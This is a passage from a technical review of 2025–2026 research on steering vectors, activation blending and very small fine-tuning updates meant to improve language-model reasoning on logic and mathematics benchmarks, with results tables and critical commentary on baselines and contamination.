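In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) tested whether the same approach works for reasoning. They steered the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three tasks. The easiest was completing sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave the ball to", where the expected word is "Anna". The other two were GSM8K and short deduction puzzles from the bAbI set.

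Højer and colleagues used the model's own correct answers as examples of good reasoning, but examples of bad reasoning were harder to collect. Asking the model for a wrong answer failed, perhaps because giving one on purpose takes good reasoning. They instead tried the model's mistakes and, separately, strings of 75 random characters. The random strings are a doubtful contrast, since the difference between a solved problem and gibberish has little to do with reasoning.

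The size of the gains is hard to judge because the paper plots accuracy against α without giving figures. Højer and colleagues call the improvement on the Pythia models slight, and report it only for the sentence task because these models could not do the other two. Mistral improved on bAbI and GSM8K. However, Højer and colleagues compared values of α on the test problems themselves, and GSM8K accuracy jumped up and down as α changed, so the best GSM8K result is probably partly luck.

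Mistral's GSM8K score improved at negative α, possibly because negative α steered the model toward good reasoning rather than away from it. Højer and colleagues computed this vector with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between good and bad examples vary most but does not determine which end of the line is the good one.

In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the task is to find the total. Without steering, Mistral added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5. With α = −2.6, it first worked out that half of two bolts is one, and answered 3. Mistral can presumably halve 2 without steering, so steering seems to have elicited an ability it already had. In another example, steering with α = 3 led it to a wrong answer.

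A vector computed from bAbI improved performance on GSM8K almost as much as one computed from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues conclude that the vector captures something common to reasoning tasks. But they don't report testing random vectors, so other vectors might have helped as much.

Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on problems with and without the words "Let's think step by step" and computed the differences. With a neutral prompt, adding the average difference to the model's activations raised GSM8K accuracy from 68% to 74%, while putting the words in the prompt gave 71%. They then sorted the differences into clusters and, for each new problem, mixed the cluster averages according to how well each matched the model's current activations. This raised accuracy to 78%. On AQuA-RAT,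 a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy was 46% without steering, 50% with the single vector and 53% with the mixture. The mixture's higher scores suggest that different problems need different steering vectors.

### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

A study of logic shows more exactly why one fixed vector can fail. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. Language models, like people, tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. The difference shows up when validity and believability come apart:

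| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are animals. | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are furniture. So all dogs are furniture. |
| Invalid | All dogs are animals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are mammals. | All dogs are animals. All cats are animals. So all dogs are cats. |

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 arguments of these four kinds from standard logical forms. They asked eight models with 1 to 9 billion weights whether each argument was valid. Besides accuracy, they measured the "content effect", which combines the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable arguments with the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments that are equally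 believable. A model that always judged correctly would have a content effect of zero.

Each model's steering vector was computed from 2,400 training arguments, as the average activation on arguments the model judged correctly minus the average on those it misjudged. Probing showed that information about validity was clearest in the third quarter of the layers, so steering was applied there, at the last token.

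With a fixed α, Llama 3.2 1B improved from 58.2% to 73.6% on 2,400 test arguments, and its content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4. Gemma 2 9B became less biased but slightly less accurate, going from 85.0% to 83.3%. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no α between −3 and 3 gave a better ratio of accuracy to content effect than no steering. (Valentino and colleagues chose the best α on the test arguments, but with 2,400 of them this should inflate the results only a little.)

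The failures occur because the vector seems mainly to push the model's verdict towards "valid" or "invalid". A negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α raised it on invalid ones. Such a push helps a model that gives one verdict too often. But if a model judges 80% of valid arguments and 80% of invalid ones correctly, a push towards "valid" might change these figures to 90% and 70%, leaving the average at 80%. To improve, this model needs a push towards "valid" for some arguments and towards "invalid" for the rest.

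Valentino and colleagues' solution, called K-CAST, chooses the direction separately for each argument. It stores the model's activation on every training argument, together with a label y, which is +1 for valid and −1 for invalid. For a new argument, it finds the k stored activations most similar to the current one and takes the majority label among them, ŷ. It then steers by

h′ = h − ŷαv

If seven of the ten nearest neighbours are valid, for instance, ŷ is +1 and K-CAST subtracts αv, which tilts the verdict towards "valid". An earlier method, CAST, compares the new activation only with summary vectors for the valid and invalid examples, which loses detail. Valentino and colleagues tested both methods on the two models that had not responded to a fixed vector:

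| | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 3B content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 77.8% | 17.5 | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points was on Llama 3.2 3B. On Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST reduced the bias but left accuracy unchanged.

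This result may not show better reasoning, because the neighbours' vote already predicts whether the argument is valid, and steering then pushes the model towards that answer. Someone who wanted only the verdict could use the vote and ignore what the model writes. The result does show that Llama's activations contain more information about validity than its answers do, which is a latent capability in a narrow sense. But K-CAST needs labelled arguments to extract that information, and the test arguments come from the same list of logical forms as the training ones.

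Valentino and colleagues also checked the fixed vectors for side effects on three models. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose on English text by 2% for Llama 3.2 1B and 9% for Gemma 2 9B. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Llama gained 4 points and Qwen 2.5 7B gained 3, but Gemma lost 10. Gemma also dropped from 92.0% to 85.6% on Rulebreakers, where ignoring content is a handicap because the test measures whether a model notices when a formally correct inference conflicts with the facts.

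### How steering for validity hurts factual knowledge

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove content more directly. They paired each argument with a version that has letters in place of its subject matter, so that "All flowers need water" becomes "All X need Y". New arguments come without an abstract version, so they trained small networks called Abstractors to take the activation on the ordinary argument and predict the abstract one, â. Steering then blends the two across several layers:

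h′ = (1 − α)h + αâ

Unlike ordinary steering, which only adds a vector to h, this formula also removes part of h. The blending weight rises from zero at the start of the argument to α at its last token. The best α was about 0.4 to 0.6, so the formula replaces roughly half of h at that last token.

Maraia and colleagues scored six models with 7 to 14 billion weights by "bias-penalised accuracy". This score is accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. A model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 20 points would score 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The models' average score rose from 58.1% to 97.0%. Mistral-7B improved most, from 30.2% to 96.1%.

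These scores seem too high to come from abstraction alone. Gemma-2-9B judges 84.0% of the abstract arguments correctly, so it should score about 84% if steering only made it treat every argument as abstract, but with steering it scores 98.0%. The difference probably comes from how Maraia and colleagues trained the Abstractors. The training targets were abstract arguments that the model had judged correctly and that had the same validity as the original, and training also pushed the predictions away from arguments of the opposite validity. The Abstractors could therefore learn the correct verdict along with the abstract form.

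As with K-CAST, the main task seems to be detecting whether an argument is valid, and the steering passes the result on to the answer. Two further results support this. A separate classifier could tell valid from invalid English arguments from the activations about 95% of the time. When Maraia and colleagues trained one Abstractor for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, then used the true label to choose between them, accuracy reached about 100% in six languages, including French and Chinese.

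Maraia and colleagues then applied the same steering to a multilingual version of MMLU. Scores on factual subjects such as geography, biology and world history fell sharply as α increased. Scores on abstract algebra and formal logic also fell, but less.

It makes sense that the same change would help with arguments and hurt on facts. To judge whether "all dogs are furniture" follows from two premises, a model needs the pattern of the sentences, and its knowledge of dogs interferes. To answer a question about the capital of Peru, it needs to know that the question is about Peru. Blending towards "All X need Y" weakens the information about what the words refer to, which makes the argument easier to judge but the factual question harder to answer. Maraia and colleagues explain the drop this way.

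Part of the explanation may also be that the Abstractors were trained on only one kind of argument. An Abstractor given a geography question still predicts the activation of an abstract argument, and blending that in could damage the response to almost any question. This would also explain why the formal-logic scores did not rise. Either way, users would have to switch the steering off for most questions.

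### Deciding when to steer

Two methods from 2026 determine automatically when to steer. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRAS, which determines once per problem whether to steer and acts on individual MLP neurons instead of the whole residual stream.

To choose the neurons, Dong and colleagues sampled several solutions to each of a few problems and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They computed each neuron's average value over the whole solution and subtracted the average for incorrect solutions from the average for correct ones. They kept only neurons whose average changed sign between the two groups, and of these they took the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of all neurons. While the model writes, AdaRAS adds α times each neuron's difference s to its value. In one layer, this adds

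α(s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …)

to the MLP output, where w₁ is the first chosen neuron's column. The method therefore amounts to a fixed steering vector in each affected layer, built from a few columns.

AdaRAS uses a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether it will fail a problem, and steers only if the classifier predicts failure. It therefore doesn't steer on most problems the model can already solve. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition for school students, when the classifier compared a problem the model failed with one it solved, it rated the failed problem as more likely to fail 83% of the time.

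Dong and colleagues compared AdaRAS with the unsteered model and with a version that chose neurons by the weights of a probe. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics (AMC-12 is an easier competition in the same series as the AIME):

| | Test problems | Unsteered | Probe-based | AdaRAS | Extra problems solved by AdaRAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 47.8% | 43.5% | 60.9% | 3 |
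| AIME 2025 | 22 | 40.9% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 3 |
| AIME, extended set | 150 | 47.3% | 48.0% | 52.7% | 8 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 4 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.8% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 10 |

The abstract reports gains of over 13 points on the two recent AIME tests, but each gain is three problems. Dong and colleagues ran each test once, always taking the most probable token. A small disturbance can change a long solution completely, so a gain of three problems could easily be luck. Predicting failure contributed one of the three problems on AIME 2024 and two of the three on AIME 2025.

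The results across benchmarks and models are more convincing. AdaRAS beat the unsteered model on all ten benchmarks, four of which test programming, and did so again on Qwen3-4B, where it solved 12 more of the 150 extended AIME problems. In a control that steered randomly chosen neurons, Qwen3-1.7B solved three fewer problems on each recent AIME test than it did without steering. AdaRAS probably produces a modest real gain, though well below 13 points on the larger tests. The gains were biggest on hard problems. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar pattern on GSM8K, where steering solutions back when they strayed from the typical path of correct ones helped on problems with six or seven steps and did little on shorter ones.

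Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, decide at every step of a solution. They wanted to fix a weakness of repeated sampling, which is that a model's attempts at a problem often follow the same wrong path. They prepared their vectors as follows:

1. They had the model solve 200 practice problems and split its solutions into steps. They marked the 20% of steps where the model was least certain how to begin.
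2. At each of these points, the same model wrote 32 possible next steps at a high temperature, and GPT-5.6 judged which ones made progress.
3. They subtracted the average activation on the unproductive steps from the activation on each productive one.
4. They sorted the points into eight to ten groups by the model's activation there, and reduced the differences in each group to between four and eight steering vectors.

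When the model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the method finds the group with the most similar activation, picks one of that group's vectors at random and adds it until the step ends. The random choice makes separate attempts more varied. The less certain the model is, the stronger the steering.

The main measure is pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single answer. The table averages results over six mathematics benchmarks. Its second and third rows show the two strongest of five baselines. The one in the third row, latent exploration decoding, uses the predictions of earlier layers to vary the next token.

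| | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B pass@4 | Qwen3-14B pass@1 | Qwen3-14B pass@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 49.1% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 50.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% | 80.8% |
| Latent exploration decoding | 50.3% | 65.0% | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| Progress-guided steering | 53.1% | 69.7% | 74.6% | 84.4% |

Three of the six benchmarks have 30 problems each, and they account for most of the average gain. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but more reliable, because that benchmark has 675 problems. Qwen3-1.7B's pass@4 there rose from 74.8% to 78.2%, or 23 more problems, and its pass@1 rose by about two points.

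Performance depends on matching the vector to the situation. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the groups, so that the model received vectors meant for other situations, pass@4 fell by up to 5% of its value, more than when they removed any other part of the method. They did not test random directions, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

The model wrote all the candidate steps, and GPT-5.6 only sorted them. Steering therefore elicits an existing ability, making the model more likely to take good steps that it could already write. Steering's lead over other methods was greatest with 2 to 16 attempts, as one would expect if the unsteered model can find many of the same solutions given enough attempts.

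Progress-guided steering also avoided the losses that Maraia and colleagues saw on factual subjects. Although the vectors came from mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 rose from 37.1% to 41.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 35.4% to 37.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The method leaves most steps unchanged and adds a vector without removing any of the original stream, so it is less likely to erase information about the question's subject.

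## Steering vectors trained to solve mathematics problems

The quality of a vector computed by averaging is limited by the quality of the contrasting texts used to compute it. Researchers can avoid choosing such texts by starting with a vector of zeros and training it until the model solves more problems. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. On most of the models they tried, the vectors raised mathematics scores about as much as training every weight did.

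### The training method

Sinii and colleagues froze all of a model's weights and trained one steering vector s for each layer. At every token, the layer's output changes from h to h + s. Training sets the vector's length as well as its direction, so there is no separate α to choose.

The model writes several solutions to each training problem. A program gives a solution a reward r of 1 if it contains the right answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Training tries to make the average reward as high as possible, by moving the vectors in the direction

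average of (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and ∇ gives the change to the vectors that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. b is the average reward for that problem. If one of four solutions is correct, b is 0.25, so the correct solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update then makes the correct solution more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect. Training therefore reinforces correct solutions that the model already writes at least occasionally.

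Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in its residual stream, so the method trains 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.0016% of what full fine-tuning trains. For Qwen2.5-14B, optimiser memory falls from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes. The model still has to write all the solutions used in training, and training Qwen2.5-1.5B took about nine hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

### Results on seven models

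For the main experiment, Sinii and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested on six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They used reinforcement learning to train every weight in the fully tuned models.

| | Six-test average: untrained | Vectors | All weights | MATH-500: untrained | Vectors | All weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
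| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 0.9% | 57.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 45.9% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 61.7% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 32.2% | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 52.2% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 52.3% | 58.7% | 58.0% |
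| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 25.7% | 29.8% |

On six of the seven models, the average scores with steering vectors and with full tuning were within a point of each other. On the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors achieved about 70% of the gain from full tuning.

A second experiment was less favourable to the vectors. This time Sinii and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K, tested them on 500 other GSM8K problems, and added a rank-4 LoRA for comparison:

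| GSM8K | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The scores near zero probably reflect answer formatting much more than arithmetic ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B have had no instruction tuning, and models without it often fail to put an answer in the required form.

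On three of the four models, the vectors ended five to seven points behind full tuning, probably partly because they have the same strength at every token. The LoRA instead changes the output matrix of each MLP block, so it adds a mixture of four directions whose strengths depend on the current neuron values. Astra's edit works similarly with one direction. Sinii and colleagues conclude that this flexibility always closes the gap, but on Llama 3.1 8B the LoRA still trailed full tuning by two points.

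The vectors sometimes did better than full tuning when the test differed from the training problems. After training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 48.7% on MATH-500 with vectors and 40.8% with full tuning. The vectors have fewer parameters, so they may have overfit GSM8K less.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined the limits of fixed vectors more closely. Using three sizes of Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Cai and colleagues trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning, then trained vectors in the original model to imitate it. On most tasks, which included science, programming and instruction following as well as mathematics, one vector per layer recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain. A single vector worked well in an early or middle layer but poorly near the output. Letting its strength vary from token to token improved performance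 at all four late layers they tested.

### What a vector does in a single layer

With a vector in every layer, it is hard to see what any one of them does. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, therefore trained one vector in one layer at a time. These are averages over the same six benchmarks, sampled at temperature 1 except in the second row:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
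| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Vector in the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Vector in the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Vector in the best single layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Vectors in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained | 43.8% | 26.4% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector of 3,584 numbers gets most of the way to full tuning. But the second row shows that part of the gain at temperature 1 is available without training, by removing the randomness from decoding. For Llama, that free improvement is about ten points, and vectors in every layer add only about four more. (The main results from 2025 already use the stronger baseline, so they do not have this problem.)

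The last layer's vector is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it. It directly makes some tokens more probable. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raises the probability of "To" the most, and nearly all of the effect falls on the first token of the response. Sinii and colleagues checked this by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and running the unmodified model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Presumably a response that opens with "To" tends to continue with something like "To find the total, we…" and then a worked solution.

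The word also added 10 to 11 points when the model always took the most probable token. Together, this decoding setting and the word raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3% to about 35% without training. With the same decoding, vectors in every layer reach 42.6%, about seven points more.

In Llama, the last layer's vector mainly promotes "Step" as the first token, but less strongly. Starting the response with "Step" worked better than using the vector when the model took the most probable token each time, perhaps because the vector keeps affecting the output long after the first token.

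In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the second-to-last layer's vector acts mostly through the last MLP block and hardly changes which tokens the attention heads attend to. Besides "To", it makes the model more likely to write words about the process, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", as well as line breaks and Python comment markers. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the process words may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

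The most effective vectors are in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained how they work. They do not seem to work by reproducing the effect of the late-layer vectors. Adding a vector at an earlier layer changes the activations at a later one, but the direction of that change is almost unrelated to the vector trained there.

There may not be a single "reasoning direction". In layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors at right angles to the first, and each did worse than the one before. Cai and colleagues found a much slower decline on a science test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their first set of vectors scored 67.5%, and the eighth, at right angles to all seven earlier sets, scored 62.0%. Cai and colleagues steered several layers at once and trained by imitation, so the two results may not conflict.

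### Moving vectors between models

Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between models with the same architecture. The results ranged from nearly full transfer to a small loss:

| Model being steered | Source of the vectors | No vectors | Borrowed vectors | Its own vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.4% | 23.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |
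| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 15.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8% | 34.8% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, other template | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 11.7% | 26.1% |

The last two rows use the same model and the same borrowed vectors, and differ only in the template, the fixed wording around each question. Changing the template alone raises the untrained score from 3.3% to 11.8%, and the borrowed vectors help only with the template used to train them. In this pair of models, then, much of the transferred benefit may have come from compensating for an unsuitable prompt.

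Without steering vectors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 35.8%, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B with its own vectors. Vectors trained for the Instruct model add only three points to its score. The developers' instruction tuning therefore gives Qwen2.5-7B most of the improvement that steering does.

Other kinds of vector can also fail to transfer. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction controlling cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained for reasoning.

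### Reinforcement learning with 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further in reducing the number of trained values. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes weights instead of activations. It first breaks each matrix W into simple pieces, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. It keeps the two strongest pieces and trains a way of remixing them:

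ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

V holds the two input directions, U the two output directions and Σ their strengths, all taken from W. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many weight matrices can share them. Thirteen trained numbers can therefore change very many weights, but only in a few preset ways.

In the paper's main result, training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%. However, the 76% baseline is doubtful. A table in the same paper, which takes its untrained scores from earlier work, lists the model at 88.2% before training. From that baseline, training 13 parameters on harder problems added only 3.6 points. The baselines probably differ because of the prompt or the scoring, and the gap between them is nearly as large as the gain from 76% to 91%.

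Harder tests leave more room for improvement. These are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and four other mathematics benchmarks:

| | Untrained | 13–16 numbers | 196–252 numbers | 392–504 numbers | All weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% | 45.0% | 46.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | not reported | 43.7% | 52.8% | 59.5% |

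The 7B instruction-tuned model gets about two thirds of the full gain with 13 trained parameters, while the 3B model gets less than a third with 16. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters across the Qwen2.5 family. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five.

The training method also mattered. With 13 numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Increasing to 120 numbers raised the supervised result to only 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model has to absorb under each method. Supervised training rewards the model for matching every token of an example answer, including wording that doesn't affect correctness. Reinforcement learning gives at most one bit per solution, indicating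 whether it is right or wrong. With 7,500 problems, four solutions each and three passes, that is at most 90,000 bits, all about correctness.

But later work suggests that reinforcement learning is not essential. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a larger LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, then used it as a teacher for a TinyLoRA student. The student generated its own answers, and the teacher provided a training signal for every token. Training rewards were 10% higher than when reinforcement learning was applied to TinyLoRA directly. Syed's tiny edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B also came from supervised training, on answers the model had generated.

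In each of these successes, the target was close to something the model already wrote. Cai and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With their vectors, a model could imitate teachers trained with reinforcement learning, but it did much worse with other teachers, and worst when the teacher's writing was furthest from its own.

### What a small update can and cannot prove

Since so few numbers are enough, the model may already have had the skill. Sinii and colleagues regard their 2025 results as evidence for this, but they rely on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. Morris and colleagues similarly theorize that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training mostly changes the style, for instance by making answers longer.

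The percentages are a misleading guide to how much information the steering vectors can store. At 16 bits each, the 131,072 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B take up about 262 kilobytes, as much as a short novel, which is in principle plenty of room for new mathematical facts. In practice, a steering vector cannot use most of this room because it adds the same thing at every token of every problem. It can change the model's general way of working, but it cannot supply different formulas for triangles and interest rates unless the later layers can already select the right one.

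TinyLoRA is stronger evidence, because its 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes at 16 bits each. The sentence "Let's think step by step" takes up 24. That is too little space to explain how to solve word problems to a reader who knows no arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in Qwen.

Even so, a model can have the parts needed for a skill without having the skill. For example, a tiny network that computes a + wb with w = 1 can add a and b but cannot subtract b from a. Changing w to −1 makes it subtract, because the parts for adding were already nearly right for subtracting. Similarly, a small update to a language model could connect existing parts into a method that the model could not use before under any prompt. The small size of an update limits how much of the model's ability can be new, but some of it may still be new.

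Zhu and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from small updates. They prove a guarantee about how well a trained model will do on new problems of the same kind. Leaving out smaller terms, its accuracy on them is, with high probability, at most

√(0.35 × C / m)

below its accuracy in training, where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. An update of 1,000 bits trained on 100,000 problems could lose only about six points. The reason is that a small update has no room to memorise the answers. The TinyLoRA students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and their guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the untrained model's score.

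Zhu and colleagues describe this as giving the model "new capabilities that generalize beyond the training data". The guarantee supports the claim that the capabilities generalize, but not that they are new. A skill the model already had would also carry over to new problems once training elicited it, and so would a habit of answering in the right format, which the general-knowledge and database tasks required. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the model before this training, with better prompts and many more attempts, because counting parameters can't distinguish them.

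The models may also have seen similar problems before. Morris and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why Qwen needs a much smaller update than Llama. If Qwen's pretraining data contained benchmark problems with their solutions, a tiny update might help the model recall them, and the score would overstate its ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only what a model memorises during the update.

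AIME 2025 took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so memorised solutions cannot explain gains on it, although practice on similar problems could. Steering vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on it from 1.7% to 12.6%, over 32 attempts per problem. Memorisation is harder to rule out for Qwen2.5-7B, because its vectors added 29 points on MATH-500, which is old enough to have been in the training data, but almost nothing on AIME 2025. Full tuning did no better on AIME 2025, so those problems may have been too hard for the model.

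## Steering a base model to reason like a reasoning model

The trained vectors in the last section often matched full tuning, but each one changes how the model works overall, so they reveal little about which separate skills the model already had. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate those skills in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which compares base models, trained only to continue text, with reasoning models, trained further to write long chains of thought before they answer. They claim that a base model can already perform each kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or planning what to do next, and that the further training mainly teaches it when to use each one. To test this, they let a base model write solutions while a reasoning model decided how to steer it.

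### Finding the kinds of reasoning step

Venhoff and colleagues did not want to decide in advance what kinds of step there are. They had reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro and split the responses into 430,122 sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a fixed list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each average from a few of them:

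sentence average ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

At most three of the z values can be nonzero for any one sentence, and training adjusts the directions to make the rebuilt average as accurate as possible. Sparse autoencoders usually have more directions than the stream has entries, but this one had only 5 to 50, so each direction had to cover a large family of similar sentences.

OpenAI's o4-mini then named each family based on what 200 of its sentences had in common. The 15 families for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B include "Planning Next Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps", which has the example "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"

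These families are less distinct than their names suggest. The list for the smallest model has both "Stating Conclusions" and "Drawing Conclusions", and the directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities near 1. This matters little for the main experiment, which needs useful groups of sentences and could work with a different grouping.

### How the reasoning model steers the base model

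For each family, Venhoff and colleagues took the 8,192 sentences that matched it best and kept the 2,048 to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. They trained a steering vector for each family, applied about 37% of the way through the base model's layers, to make those sentences more probable given the preceding text. They also trained one general vector on whole responses to capture what the reasoning model's responses have in common.

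The two models then solve a problem together as a "hybrid", one token at a time:

1. The reasoning model reads the text so far, and the sparse autoencoder finds the family that is most active in its activations.
2. The base model proposes a next token with that family's vector added, once for each of several steering strengths.
3. The reasoning model scores the proposals, and the hybrid keeps the one that the reasoning model finds most probable.

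The paper's 2025 version reports five pairs of models. "Gap closed" is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain over the base model. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The other reasoning models learned by training on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, a form of distillation.

| Base model | Reasoning model | MATH-500: base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed | Tokens steered | GSM8K: gap closed |
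| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 11% | no gap |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% | 16% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% | 8% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 10% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12% | 58% |

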